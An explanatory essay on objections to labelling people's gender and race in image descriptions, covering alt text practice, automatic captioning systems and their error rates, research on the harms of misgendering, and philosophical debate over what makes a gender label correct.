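# Objections to classifying people by gender and race in image descriptions

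## What is at stake when an image description names someone's gender or race?

An image description puts a picture into words for people who cannot see it. On the web it is usually alt text (short for "alternative text"), a few words or sentences stored in the page's code, which sighted visitors rarely notice. Many blind and low-vision people browse with a screen reader, software that speaks the contents of a page or sends them to a Braille display. When it reaches an image, it reads out the alt text. Without alt text, the user may learn only that an image is there.

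Someone describing a picture of a person has to decide whether to call that person a woman or a man, Black or white, often with only the picture to go on. Critics argue that it is wrong to categorize people this way based on their looks, and that greater accuracy would not make it right. The opposing argument is that blind readers should be able to know what sighted people see at a glance.

### Who writes alt text, and why so much of it is missing

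The "alt" attribute entered HTML, the language of web pages, in 1995. It was first meant for people whose browsers could not display images or who preferred not to load them. Visually impaired users were not named as an intended audience until the specification of late 1997, according to Gleason, Carrington and colleagues (2019) in *It's almost like they're trying to hide it*. Website developers and authors write most alt text by hand. On social media, the person who uploads the photo is responsible for writing it.

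People who write image descriptions have to choose what to mention, and there is no formula for this. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the consortium that sets the web's technical standards, leaves the wording to the author, who must judge it from the image's use and context. A bird's exact appearance may need only a brief mention on a website about parks but a full description on a website about birds. Salience is the term for whether a feature matters enough in its context to mention.

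Often nobody describes an image at all. Gleason and colleagues collected 1.09 million tweets with images in June 2018 and found descriptions on only 0.1% of them, two years after Twitter had introduced a feature for adding them. The feature was off by default, which explains much of the shortfall, but even users who had switched it on described only about half of their images. The researchers interviewed 20 people who had written descriptions and heard that they forgot, lacked the time, or did not know what to include.

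Professionally built pages do better, though not well. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, tests the home pages of a million leading websites every year. It found that 18.5% of their images had no alt text (WebAIM, 2025). Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had text of doubtful use: a file name, the word "image", or a repeat of the neighbouring text. *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026) reports that a year later more than one image in four still had missing, repetitive or questionable alt text, while the average number of images on a home page had risen from 58.6 to 66.6.

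Knowing what to write is particularly hard for pictures of people. An author can follow the web's accessibility guidelines fully and still not know whether to write "woman". The guidelines ask for the most important information that the surrounding text does not already give, but, as *It's Complicated* (Bennett, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) points out, they offer no advice on when and how to describe a person's appearance respectfully.

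### From lists of tags to whole sentences

For a long time, people who couldn't see an image relied on others to describe it. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) lists friends and family, volunteers or paid workers reached through services such as Be My Eyes and VizWiz, and trained interpreters from the company Aira. These helpers can be very good, but they have to be available, and no such service could describe images as fast as they appear in a social media feed.

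Software can write basic image descriptions. When Facebook (2016) launched its automatic alt text, it gave the example "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors." Systems of this kind work from a fixed list of concepts. A neural network trained on many labeled photographs scores how likely each concept is to be in a new picture, and the program outputs the concepts whose scores exceed a confidence threshold. Facebook set this threshold at about 80% for ordinary concepts and as high as 98% for a few sensitive ones, according to *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021).

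The reason for such caution was that a mistake could do the listener more harm than an omission. In *Accessibility Research*, an account of Facebook's user studies, Schiller and Farivar (2017) give the example of a small woman whom the software tags as a child. A blind friend, unable to see the error as a sighted friend would, may trust the tag and post an embarrassing comment under the photo.

Raising the confidence threshold reduces the number of wrong tags but leaves more pictures without a tag. A tag counts as wrong here if it disagrees with the ground truth, the labels that the developers treat as correct when they train and score the system. If annotators labelled people "woman" or "man" by looking at them, then 98% confidence refers to how annotators would label this face. No threshold setting can establish whether the annotators were right, or whether anybody should have been sorting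 faces in this way.

Vision-language models have since replaced tag lists. They take images and text as input, answer in sentences, and can respond to follow-up questions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used such a system in their daily lives and submitted 551 diary entries. The descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy, compared with 1.96 in the same team's earlier diary study of an older captioning model. However, 22.2% of the answers to users' requests were incorrect. That error rate is probably out of date, because the application ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since superseded several times. The improvement in plain descriptions is more likely to hold.

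Identity terms are also harder to exclude when a model writes full sentences. A company can remove "woman" from a fixed list of tags, but a model that writes sentences can draw on the whole language, and English sentences about people are full of gendered nouns and pronouns. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduces sample outputs, including one from Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, about "a confident young Black woman in a sharp black suit". That phrase assigns the person an age, race, gender and state of mind. A few samples from a paper about disability cannot show how often models do this, but they show how easily such terms fit into an ordinary caption.

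Human and automated description are also less distinct than they were. In *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures*, a 2026 study, experts in human-computer interaction rated descriptions that professionals had written with generative AI above human-only ones on all five criteria. The images were figures for research papers, which don't raise the question of anyone's gender. It still makes sense to use one word, describer, for a person, a program or the two together when they produce a description.

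### Four parties to one sentence

The person pictured, whom Bennett and colleagues call the "photographee", seldom has a say in the wording and may never learn of it. They risk losing control over how others come to know them, and a wrong word makes the loss worse. Their privacy is also at stake, especially when software can recognise a face and supply a name.

Blind readers want the information that sighted readers get from the same page. They also have an interest in not being misled, and they are more vulnerable to a wrong description than sighted readers because they cannot check it against the picture.

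Whoever posts the image, which may be someone in it, a newspaper or an event organiser, also has a stake, because writing and checking descriptions takes work. Hanley and colleagues report that Facebook's researchers considered asking people to approve the machine's text for their own photos, but worried that this would take posters a lot of effort and leave blind users feeling socially indebted. The researchers also wondered whether automatic text might undercut posters' creative ownership of their pictures.

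Whoever describes an image chooses the words and is responsible for them, but describers work under very different conditions. A museum cataloguing a new portrait may be able to ask the sitter how they want to be described. Facebook was receiving 350 million images a day, according to a figure Hanley and colleagues cite, which is too many for anyone to ask the people in them.

The same person may read image descriptions, write them and be described in them. Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users, all of whom were also people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Twenty-two posted photos at least once a month, and 21 of those wrote descriptions for them. People in that position want to know what others look like, and they also know what it is like to have a stranger guess their race or gender. The dispute is therefore not between blind people on one side and transgender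 people or people of colour on the other.

### One photograph, four descriptions

A trade union might need alt text for a photograph it wants to put on its website. The photograph, taken at a public meeting, shows a speaker with short grey hair and dark brown skin, in a suit, standing under a banner that reads "Equal pay now". Here are four possible descriptions.

| What the describer uses | Description |
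|---|---|
| Identity terms | A Black woman in a suit speaks under a banner reading "Equal pay now". |
| Appearance terms | A person with short grey hair and dark brown skin, in a suit, speaks under a banner reading "Equal pay now". |
| Only "a person" | A person speaks under a banner reading "Equal pay now". |
| Name and self-description | Robin Ellis, who describes herself as a Black woman, speaks under a banner reading "Equal pay now". |

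An identity term, such as "woman" or "Black", places a person in a social category, while an appearance term, such as "short grey hair" or "dark brown skin", describes a visible feature. Two people could agree about every visible detail of the photograph and still disagree about whether the speaker is a woman, or is Black, and looking harder would not settle it. If they disagreed about whether the speaker's hair is grey or blond, a better print might settle it.

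Each candidate description has a drawback. "A Black woman" is short, and given the banner, the speaker's gender may be a large part of what the picture is meant to show, but the describer has inferred it. The appearance terms leave the inference to the reader and give little evidence for it. Grey hair and a suit fit a man as well as a woman, while a sighted visitor can also see the speaker's face, build and stance. "A person" cannot be wrong about Ellis but tells the reader almost nothing about her. The version with her name works only if the union knows who she is and how she describes herself, and if she is content to have that on the website.

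Ellis's self-identification is her own account of her gender and race, while her perceived gender or race is the category that onlookers assign to her by sight. The two happen to match, so the union's "Black woman" is true. If the speaker were a man or non-binary, the photograph could look exactly the same, but the same description would misgender them, which means referring to or treating someone as a gender that is not theirs. The describer could not tell this from the image.

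Automatic gender recognition software assigns a gender to a person from an image, a video or a voice. *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, by Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, describes a common method in which the program extracts features such as facial hair, compares them with samples already labelled by gender, and declares a match if they are similar enough. Engineers have built such systems since the early 1990s, for purposes such as marketing and security. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) argues that research in the field consistently treats gender as binary, unchangeable and readable from the body. Both works predate vision-language models, which need no separate gender module, but the definition still covers a model that describes Ellis as a "woman", because it has assigned a gender from an image.

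### The claim

Hanley and colleagues wrote in 2021 that describing people more accurately or cautiously "does not sidestep the normative objections to engaging in gender and racial classification". They compared Facebook's policies with the guidelines of two American museums where people write the descriptions by hand. They grant that human describers have real advantages over software, because they can consider the context, notice when they are unsure, contact the person pictured, or leave out gender or race. But museum staff, too, can describe people in terms that those people did not choose.

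Hanley and colleagues argue that accuracy is only one of several questions, using a wheelchair as an example. Software can probably recognise one with high confidence, and there is little dispute about what counts as a wheelchair, but mentioning it can still be out of place if the picture has nothing to do with disability. "Woman" and "Asian" are harder because people disagree about the categories themselves and about how much of them anyone can see.

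The claim is broad. Hamidi and colleagues and Keyes were writing about software and gender. Hanley and colleagues extend the objection to human describers and to race, and neither extension is automatic. A person who looks at Ellis and says "woman" is doing something people do constantly, and race may not depend on self-identification in the way that gender does. The claim would also fail if every complaint about labels turned out to be a complaint about mistaken labels, because a describer who never made mistakes would then be doing nothing wrong. For the claim to hold, there must be something wrong with describing Ellis as "a Black woman" even though she would use those words of herself.

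Even if better accuracy would not resolve an objection, other considerations may outweigh it. Hanley and colleagues do not rule out describing how people look. They suggest that withholding every visual cue to gender from blind readers could itself be paternalistic, since sighted people are free to draw their own conclusions, including wrong ones.

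## What harm does a wrong label do, and is it worse from a machine?

Suppose the speaker in the union's photograph is a man. The website describes him to blind visitors as "a Black woman", and they have no reason to doubt it. Greater accuracy would prevent such mistakes, so it could in principle resolve this objection. How serious the objection is depends on how misgendering affects people and who experiences it.

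### Why misgendering can harm someone

In *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, Kapusta (2016) distinguishes psychological, moral and political harms. The article is about transgender women, though Kapusta accepts that trans men and other gender-nonconforming people may suffer in the same way.

The psychological harm comes through microaggressions, everyday slights that convey a low opinion of a group, whether or not the speaker intends it. One slight may look trivial, but people who face them constantly may develop anxiety, fatigue, depression and a habit of watching for the next one.

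The moral harms concern a person's standing to say who she is. When others persistently classify a trans woman as a man, they deny her a part in shaping what "man" and "woman" mean, and she may lack words for her experience that other people will understand. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice. Persistent misgendering can also wear away self-respect, by which Kapusta means a person's sense that her plans are worth pursuing. The political harms come from institutions. A trans woman whose identity card says "male" may have to keep explaining herself to police officers and insurers, and she is more exposed to abuse.

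Kapusta tests these ideas on an invented case. Laura is a trans woman of about fifty-five whom most strangers take for a man, and her doctor calls her a "man" when she comes for a prostate examination. Laura objects because he is denying who she is, though he may mean the word only as a statement about her anatomy, which she doesn't dispute. Kapusta argues that the doctor should stop calling her that, since he can discuss her prostate in other words.

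Only some of this applies to alt text. A caption cannot change anyone's identity card, and it cannot upset Laura if she never comes across it. But sighted people occasionally see alt text. Hanley and colleagues recount that during an outage in July 2019, Facebook showed automatic descriptions in place of pictures, and many sighted users read them for the first time. A wrong label can also affect Laura through a blind reader, who may conclude from the description of a group photo that she is a man and address her as one.

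The philosophy blog post *What is the wrong of misgendering?*, from Justice Everywhere, assumes that misgendering causes enough distress to count as psychological harm, and that inflicting such harm without justification is wrong. It also holds that treating someone as having a gender means applying the norms of a particular gender role to them. A one-line caption does little to apply those norms by itself, but it gives readers a reason to start applying them.

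A wrong label can also harm people who are not trans. Strangers may take a woman with a buzzcut and a flannel shirt for a man, even though she has always thought of herself as a woman. Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology call this identity denial and say that it does particular harm when it is repeated.

### Distress, and the difficulty of finding its cause

Kapusta bases an argument on the assumption that misgendering causes these harms. Psychologists and public health researchers have tried to measure them. Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, analysed the answers of 1,091 non-binary people to a 2019 survey. Of these, 59% said that people misgendered them every day, compared with 25% of the trans women and men in the same survey. When it happened, 58% felt very or quite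 upset, 25% neutral, and 17% were not much bothered.

Those answers leave little doubt that misgendering upsets many people at the time. Lasting damage to mental health is harder to establish. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 20, participants who experienced misgendering weekly or monthly scored about 0.8 points lower than those who experienced it daily. Adjusting for age, income, disability, social support and several other factors reduced the difference to about 0.56 points, which is small but still statistically significant. Participants who experienced misgendering once a year or less also had lower depression scores, by 2.4 points on a 30-point scale. After adjustment, that difference shrank to 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

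A survey taken at a single moment cannot show whether misgendering or anxiety came first. Misgendering may make people anxious, but anxious people may also hide their gender more often, so that acquaintances who don't know it misgender them more. Participants who used different names or pronouns in different settings did report more misgendering.

The adjustment could also conceal a real effect. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that friends and community may lessen the harm, and their calculation adjusts for both. Depression was also so common in the sample that there was little variation for misgendering to explain. The average depression score was 15.2, and the usual threshold for further screening is 10. The researchers think misgendering probably has something to do with depression and call for stronger causal studies.

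Other surveys have found associations without settling the question. *Minority stressors and their associations with severe psychological distress among gender-diverse people* combined two samples, totaling 363 people with an average age of 22, and compared family rejection, threats of harm, and "identity invalidation" such as misgendering. Only invalidation was still associated with distress after adjustment. *Associations Between Misgendering, Invalidation, Pride, Community Connectedness, and Trauma Among Nonbinary Adults* found that misgendering was associated with symptoms of post-traumatic stress among 610 people in the United States and Canada. Feeling connected to a community did not significantly weaken that link, which is some evidence against the idea that it protects people from the effects of misgendering. An earlier study by McLemore in 2018, which Jacobsen and colleagues discuss,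 did not adjust for other factors. It linked misgendering to depression and stress but not to anxiety, almost the reverse of the Canadian result.

Hamidi and colleagues cite an American survey of trans people in which 56% of those who regularly faced misgendering at work had attempted suicide, compared with 41% of all respondents. These figures cannot show that the misgendering led to the attempts. Some attempts may have happened years before the job, and a workplace where colleagues misgender someone is likely to be hostile in other ways.

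These studies are about misgendering in people's lives generally, and none measured the effect of a caption. Trans PULSE Canada's *Impact of Misgendering on Non Binary Peoples Health and Wellbeing in Canada* (2022), a conference presentation from the project behind the Canadian survey, notes that the impact may depend on who does it, where, and whether it is deliberate. One accidental "he" in alt text that the person may never see probably does far less harm than a colleague who says "he" every morning. The more serious worry is that captions will add to the misgendering that many people already face daily.

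### Who gets the wrong labels

Mistakes about gender are more common for some groups than others, and the two best-known studies of this disparity predate vision-language models. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the faces by skin tone as well as gender. The classifiers' highest error rate was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

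*Gender Shades* sorted everyone into male or female, as the classifiers did. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) instead used people's own descriptions of their gender in *How Computers See Gender*. They collected 2,450 Instagram photographs with hashtags such as #woman, #transman and #nonbinary, 350 for each of seven genders, and ran them through four commercial services. On average, the services correctly classified 98.3% of the women and 97.6% of the men, but only 87.3% of the trans women and 70.5% of the trans men. They misclassified every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person, because "male" and "female" were the only labels they could output.

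Those figures are out of date. Today's models are much more capable, and they can write "person". They may well make fewer mistakes about people who look the way most women or men look. But greater capability helps less when the picture does not contain the answer, and recent audits suggest that models still make little use of alternatives such as "person".

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used the vision-language model InternVL2-8B to label the people in AI-generated pictures. When the researchers added "nonbinary" to the possible answers, the model gave it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, or about one in 17,000. This suggests that offering a category does not ensure that a model will use it, though it is not an error rate, because generated figures have no gender identity. The researchers also checked a sample of the pictures in which the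 model had reported no recognisable gender, to see whether they showed people who looked non-binary. The sample contained figures in shadow, far away or out of focus, as well as isolated body parts, infants and non-human creatures. In that sample, at least, "unclear" meant that the gender cues were hard to see, and had little to do with whether visible cues were reliable.

Pictures that give no sign of a person's gender can show which gender a model assumes by default. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, including firefighter, nurse and chef, after a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender. Four models were asked to describe what the person was doing, to see whether they would mention gender unprompted, and were separately made to guess "male" or "female".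 As the title indicates, the models leaned away from identifying the figures as women. All four were small open models from 2025 or earlier, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

Neither audit shows how often a current model misgenders real trans people. Measuring that would require photographs of people who had stated their gender and agreed to take part, but large audits usually have only the pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses three vision-language models to help label people in a very large collection of web images. The researchers trained their own classifier mainly on images where all three models agreed, so a mistake shared by all three can be treated as correct. They acknowledge that the labels record perceived binary gender and do not cover non-binary people.

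Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, explain why such labels can still be useful. Much discrimination against women depends on how others perceive them, as when a man harasses someone in the street without knowing how they identify. Labels of perceived gender can therefore support a sound estimate of how women fare as a group. But they are poor at detecting discrimination against people who depart from gender norms, which Dong and Wang think bias research has neglected. A model could pass a standard gender audit and still often misgender trans people.

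Some labelling errors are degrading whatever the person's identity. Google's photo-tagging software once labelled Black people as "gorillas". According to Hanley and colleagues, Facebook's researchers cited the incident as a reason for requiring high confidence before showing certain tags. Greater accuracy would have prevented this error, but a handful of such tags among millions of correct ones would barely change an average accuracy score.

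### How a 97.72% accurate system can fail one person in three

The same arithmetic applies to groups. In an invented example, a system describes 1,000,000 people, 10,000 of whom are trans or non-binary. It assigns the right gender to 70% of the trans and non-binary people and to 98% of the others.

| | Other people | Trans and non-binary people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People described | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
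| Right label | 970,200 | 7,000 | 977,200 |
| Wrong label | 19,800 | 3,000 | 22,800 |
| Risk of a wrong label | 2% | 30% | 2.28% |

The developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.72%, even though a trans or non-binary person is 15 times as likely as anyone else to be mislabeled. Most of the wrong labels, 19,800 of them, go to people who are neither trans nor non-binary, so a developer who only counted mistakes would concentrate on those. Raising accuracy for this majority from 98% to 99% would lift the overall score by almost one percentage point, but it would also double the risk to trans and non-binary people relative to everyone else's. Eliminating every mistake about trans and non-binary people would add only 0.3 points.

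Even the 30% error rate is an average. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people were non-binary and the system could only output "woman" or "man", it could label every trans woman and trans man correctly, mislabel every non-binary person, and still be 70% accurate.

A confidence threshold withholds a label when the system's confidence score is low, so it doesn't prevent mistakes made with high confidence. The score only reflects how annotators labelled similar faces. If a trans man looks like the people they labelled "woman", the system may label him "woman" with 99% confidence.

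Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stricter threshold withholds the label from 150,000 people in the majority, including 15,000 of the 19,800 who would have received a wrong one. It also withholds 2,000 labels from the trans and non-binary people, 600 of which were wrong. Among those who still get a label, the majority's risk of a wrong one falls from 2% to under 0.6%, while the risk for trans and non-binary people stays at 30%, or 2,400 out of 8,000. The system now makes fewer mistakes in both groups, and the accuracy of the labels it does give has risen to over 99%, but the ratio between the two risks has grown from 15 to more than 50. With other numbers the gap could narrow, but a stricter threshold doesn't guarantee that, and the developer cannot set a stricter one just for trans people without first knowing who they are.

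### Thirteen people on being misgendered by software

Hamidi and colleagues asked 13 trans people, including non-binary people, whether a mistake about their gender feels worse coming from a machine than from a person. They interviewed participants by telephone, and most interviews lasted over an hour. Three of the 13 worked in technology. The researchers described possible uses of automatic gender recognition in marketing, security and robots that interact with people, and asked participants to imagine software getting their gender right or wrong.

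Seven participants thought that misgendering by a machine would be worse than misgendering by a person. Some did not want another source of it. One called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts" and saw no reason to have a robot add to them. Others pointed out that they could correct a person but might never find out what a program had recorded. Several feared that a machine's label would seem more authoritative, because people think of computers as precise and impartial. One man said that a mathematical analysis of his face would make the mistake hurt more than a person's uncertain impression would. Another participant knew that software reflects its developers' biases and found that worse still, since a whole team would have contributed to the error.

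Three people expected a wrong label to feel the same from a machine as from a person. They saw machines as no less subjective than people, and one said that a person would ultimately be responsible for designing the system.

The other three would have minded being misgendered less by a machine than by a person. Two said they would blame faulty technology and think less of its designers. The third reasoned that a person who misgenders someone may mean something by it, whereas a robot's judgement is only "fake objective". That participant was also among those who worried about the apparent objectivity of computers, so the division into seven, three and three simplifies what people said.

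None of the 13 participants welcomed gender recognition or could think of a benefit it would bring its users. Some feared that governments would use it to keep trans people out of public toilets or to track them. But the scenarios left out blind readers, who have the most obvious use for the information, and the participants were responding to imagined events. Thirteen interviews can reveal reasons for concern, but not how common each view is among trans people.

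Hamidi and colleagues write that they are "not necessarily arguing for the elimination of gender recognition from technology". They recommend leaving gender out where a system does not need it, telling people when software will assign them a gender, letting them opt out, and asking them to define their own gender. This advice suits a service with registered users better than it suits image description, where the person pictured may be a passer-by who has no account and does not know the picture exists.

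### What changes when the describer is a machine

The clearest difference between a human describer and a machine is scale. The Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago, one of the two museums that Hanley and colleagues studied, has a collection of 2,500 pieces, so a careless describer there could misgender a few hundred people at most. Software that describes hundreds of millions of photographs a day can misgender that many in minutes, even with a much lower error rate.

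A machine's mistakes are also more uniform. If ten people described Laura, some might write "woman" and some "man", but if ten websites used the same model, she could be "a man" on all of them. Kapusta proposes judging a definition of "woman" by what would happen to people like Laura if society adopted it widely. Wide adoption is hypothetical among human describers, who will go on disagreeing, but a popular captioning model comes closer to putting one usage into effect.

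Dong and Wang add that people can challenge each other's expectations and so change them, while a model stays the same until its developer decides to update it. They mention trans people who run their own photographs through gender classifiers to find out whether they "pass" (whether others would see them as the gender they are). Someone who gets the wrong answer can change their hair or the angle of their jaw, but they cannot contest the classifier's standard for what a man looks like.

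Being able to correct a person is an advantage, but it is easy to overrate. In the Canadian survey, only 13% of non-binary participants corrected others most or all of the time. Correcting people is tiring and sometimes risky. An online form that let the person pictured change a caption once, for every site that used it, might be easier than a series of awkward conversations. But with automated captions, the person usually has to discover the mistake first and then find somebody with the power to fix it.

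The effect of a machine's apparent objectivity is harder to assess. Dong and Wang argue that it makes human guesses about gender seem more acceptable and can support deliberate hostility. This is plausible, and several of the 13 participants shared the concern, but it depends on how people respond to computers, and some participants responded with contempt for the machine. They were speaking in 2018 or earlier, and people may find it harder to dismiss a model as stupid now that it writes fluent, mostly accurate paragraphs about everything else in the picture.

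Blind readers cannot check a caption against the photograph, but they do not always trust it. Hanley and colleagues note that both Facebook's researchers and Bennett's team repeatedly found blind users sceptical and cautious about limited or unreliable descriptions. Facebook encouraged this caution by opening every automatic description with "Image may contain". It also tried attaching a level of certainty to each tag, but users found this cumbersome and hard to interpret. A sentence such as "A woman speaks at a meeting" includes neither warning, and readers cannot tell from it whether the describer knew the speaker or guessed.

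Human describers write sentences like that too, which is Hanley and colleagues' main reply to anyone who blames only the machine. One of the museums tells its staff to make no assumptions about gender, yet the sample descriptions in its guidelines use gendered words throughout. Software, however, can be built to estimate its uncertainty and withhold a label when it is high.

The reply is convincing for the person in the picture. If the union's web editor types "woman" under a photograph of a man, the editor misgenders him just as a captioning model would. But a model's mistake can spread further, and he can do less about it. When the mistake is the editor's, the man can write to the union, and someone there can change the caption the same afternoon. If the word came from a model that thousands of other websites also use, the union can still correct its own page, but the next site to post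 his picture may call him a woman again.

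## What would make a gender label correct?

Suppose again that the speaker in the union's photograph is a man. He complains that the caption "a Black woman" is wrong, and most people would agree with him. But the web editor could reply that nine out of ten visitors see a woman in the photograph, so by that measure the caption is accurate. They disagree about whether the word "woman" has to match the speaker's gender or how he looks to visitors.

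Every accuracy figure for gender labels depends on whose answers count as the ground truth. Suppose a system labels 100 people "woman". Annotators who look at the pictures agree with 97 of the labels, but when the people themselves are asked, 93 say they are women. The system is 97% accurate if the annotators' answers count and 93% accurate if the people's own answers do, and improving the software cannot settle which figure to quote.

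Keyes quotes two papers that applied gender recognition software to Twitter users. One supported its results with the software's own average confidence, 95.22%. The other compared the software's labels with words in people's profiles, such as "mom" or "husband". The software labelled 82% of the 2,433 users with a female term as female, and 86% of the 2,033 with a male term as male. Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures that show somebody else, such as the user's child. But the confidence figure could not have revealed any of them, because the software computed it without using what people said about their own gender.

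### One photograph, four standards

A describer who writes "woman" could be making a claim about the person's sex, self-identification, social position (how their society treats them), or perceived gender. The table shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Every case uses the union's photograph and supposes that most people who see it take the speaker for a woman, so the cases differ only in who the speaker is.

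| Who the speaker is | Sex | Self-identification | Social position | Perceived gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Ellis, if she is not trans | right | right | right | right |
| A trans woman whom others treat as a woman | wrong | right | right | right |
| A trans man whom others still treat as a woman | right | wrong | right | right |
| A man who is not trans, photographed at an odd angle | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

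The sex column assumes that transition does not change a person's sex, which some people dispute. The last column never changes, because it depends only on the photograph and the people looking at it. If Ellis's face were in shadow in a different photograph and most viewers took her for a man, "woman" would be the wrong label for her by that standard.

Only on perceived gender, therefore, could a better describer be sure of reaching 100% from the picture alone.

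### Social position and identity

The social position standard comes from Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*. She defines a woman, roughly, as someone whom a society subordinates because people perceive or imagine her to have a female's reproductive capacities. Haslanger asked what purpose the concept should serve, and proposed a meaning that would help feminists understand sexual oppression and work against it, rather than reporting what English speakers mean by the word. Her definition suits the union's photograph rather well, since the important fact about the speaker under the equal pay banner may be that employers pay her less because they take her for a woman.

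One difficulty with this definition is that it excludes any woman whom nobody subordinates. Jenkins, in *Gender Identity and the Concept of Woman* (2016), concentrates on the objection that it marginalises trans women. The definition excludes Laura, the trans woman in Kapusta's example, if most people take her for a man and so do not treat her as they treat women. Jenkins wants a concept of "woman" that respects how trans people identify, and therefore recognises gender as identity alongside gender as social class.

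Jenkins explains gender identity as a kind of internal map. Someone has a woman's gender identity if her map has formed to guide a person whom others class as a woman through the situations that women typically face. She need not approve of what is on the map. She may, for example, think it absurd that women are supposed to shave their legs and still experience this as a rule that applies to her. This account also avoids the circularity of defining "woman" only as "someone who identifies as a woman", which does not explain what that person identifies as. Jenkins explains identity through how others class people, which she can describe without mentioning identity.

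Byrne, in *Are Women Adult Human Females?* (2020), objects that Jenkins assumes as a premise that trans women are women, although a number of feminist philosophers have denied it. He also points out that people call a one-year-old a girl without hesitation, though she is too young to identify as anything. A describer who used only self-identification could not call any baby "a baby girl". This doesn't refute an identity standard for adults, but it suggests that speakers also use other standards.

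### Sex, and whether "woman" has a single meaning

Byrne argues that someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female, and that this is a biological category like "vertebrate", unlike social categories such as "wife" or "firefighter". He thinks his most compelling argument may be about vocabulary. English has "doe", "sow", "hen" and "mare" for adult females of other species, so it would be astonishing if it had no such word for humans, and "woman" is the only candidate. He adds that people know Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent ancestor of all living humans through the female line, was a woman, even though they know almost nothing else about her except that she was human and had children.

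Byrne uses two examples against social accounts. In the 2010 French film *Majorité Opprimée*, men push the prams and women harass them in the street. Viewers describe this as men in women's roles, and do not conclude that the men have become women. The journalist Norah Vincent lived for a time as a man called Ned, joined a men's bowling team, and wrote a book about it, but did not become a man by passing as one. Byrne doesn't discuss captions, but Vincent's case also counts against perceived gender as the test of who is a man. A photograph of Ned with the bowling team would show someone whom onlookers took for a man but who was not one by sex or self-identification.

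In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Dembroff replies that Byrne assumes "woman" has a single meaning and selects his evidence to fit it. Newspapers also use the word in ways that conflict with his thesis. Dembroff quotes a 2019 report on the killing of at least 22 transgender people, which called nearly all the victims "black women". The philosopher Talia Bettcher argues that "woman" has a different meaning in trans-inclusive communities, where it ordinarily covers trans women. Byrne answers that the philosophical literature is about the dominant meaning. Dembroff thinks this begs the question, since much of that literature is about the other meanings.

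Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, replies instead that Byrne's arguments give no reason to doubt that trans women are women. Heartsilver attributes much of the interest in Byrne's paper to readers who assume that its conclusion easily leads to that doubt. Byrne (2022) responds to these objections in *The Female of the Species*.

Byrne's examples show that people often use "woman" for adult human females. It is harder to show that this is the only correct use, and the trans-inclusive usage that Bettcher describes is evidence that some people correctly use the word for others too. The philosopher Jennifer Saul tries to account for this with a definition that varies by context. Very roughly, a woman is a human who resembles most biologically female people in whatever respect matters in that conversation. In a clinic, that might be anatomy, and at a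 support group it might be how people identify. Byrne objects that "Jazz and Jane are both girls" would then be false if Jazz is a trans girl and Jane is her baby sister, because Jane does not identify as anything. Dembroff answers that one context can allow more than one kind of resemblance.

Saul's idea works best when speaker and listener are in the same conversation, and the writer and readers of alt text usually aren't. The union's editor writes a caption once, and strangers hear it for years. Dembroff quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who thinks teenagers probably mean something quite different by gender terms than their grandparents do. Both may visit the union's website, so the editor can mean "woman" in one sense and a reader can take it in another without either of them finding out.

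Adopting Byrne's definition would not settle what the editor should write, either. Byrne imagines people with a fictional condition who have no sex chromosomes but look and behave just like women. He thinks others should call them "women" even if, strictly speaking, they are not.

### What 58 papers took gender to be

Engineers who built gender recognition software seldom discussed this, so Keyes inferred their assumptions from their papers. Keyes searched the entire archives of seven leading pattern-recognition journals and conferences, chosen by H-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a venue's articles. Reading the abstracts to select papers produced a sample of 58 from 1995 to 2017, of which 28 focused on gender recognition and 30 used it to test a more general technique.

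Keyes then checked each paper's text and graphs for three assumptions: that gender is binary, that it is immutable, and that it is physiological, meaning that it shows in the body.

| Assumption | Papers focused on gender | Other papers | All 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 82.1% | 40% | 60.3% |

Keyes counted a paper as binary if it called gender classification a two-way problem, or if its data had only two labels and it never mentioned that this might leave anyone out. To code a paper as physiological, Keyes mostly looked for references to bodily features, such as the eyes or mouth, as clues to gender. Immutability required more interpretation. In one paper, the researchers remarked that a face labelled "female" was probably "a man in a wig". Keyes took this as a sign that they assumed gender was immutable,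 since they had not considered that the person might be trans. Another paper listed gender with age and race as biological traits.

A paper that used two labels without comment counted as treating gender as binary, but a paper that didn't discuss whether gender can change usually didn't count as treating it as immutable. The 72.4% figure therefore doesn't imply that the remaining papers accepted that gender can change, and Keyes says that many never raised the matter. The physiological figure for papers without a focus on gender is low largely because many of them didn't discuss whether gender is physiological. Some papers relied on other aspects of appearance instead, such as lipstick.

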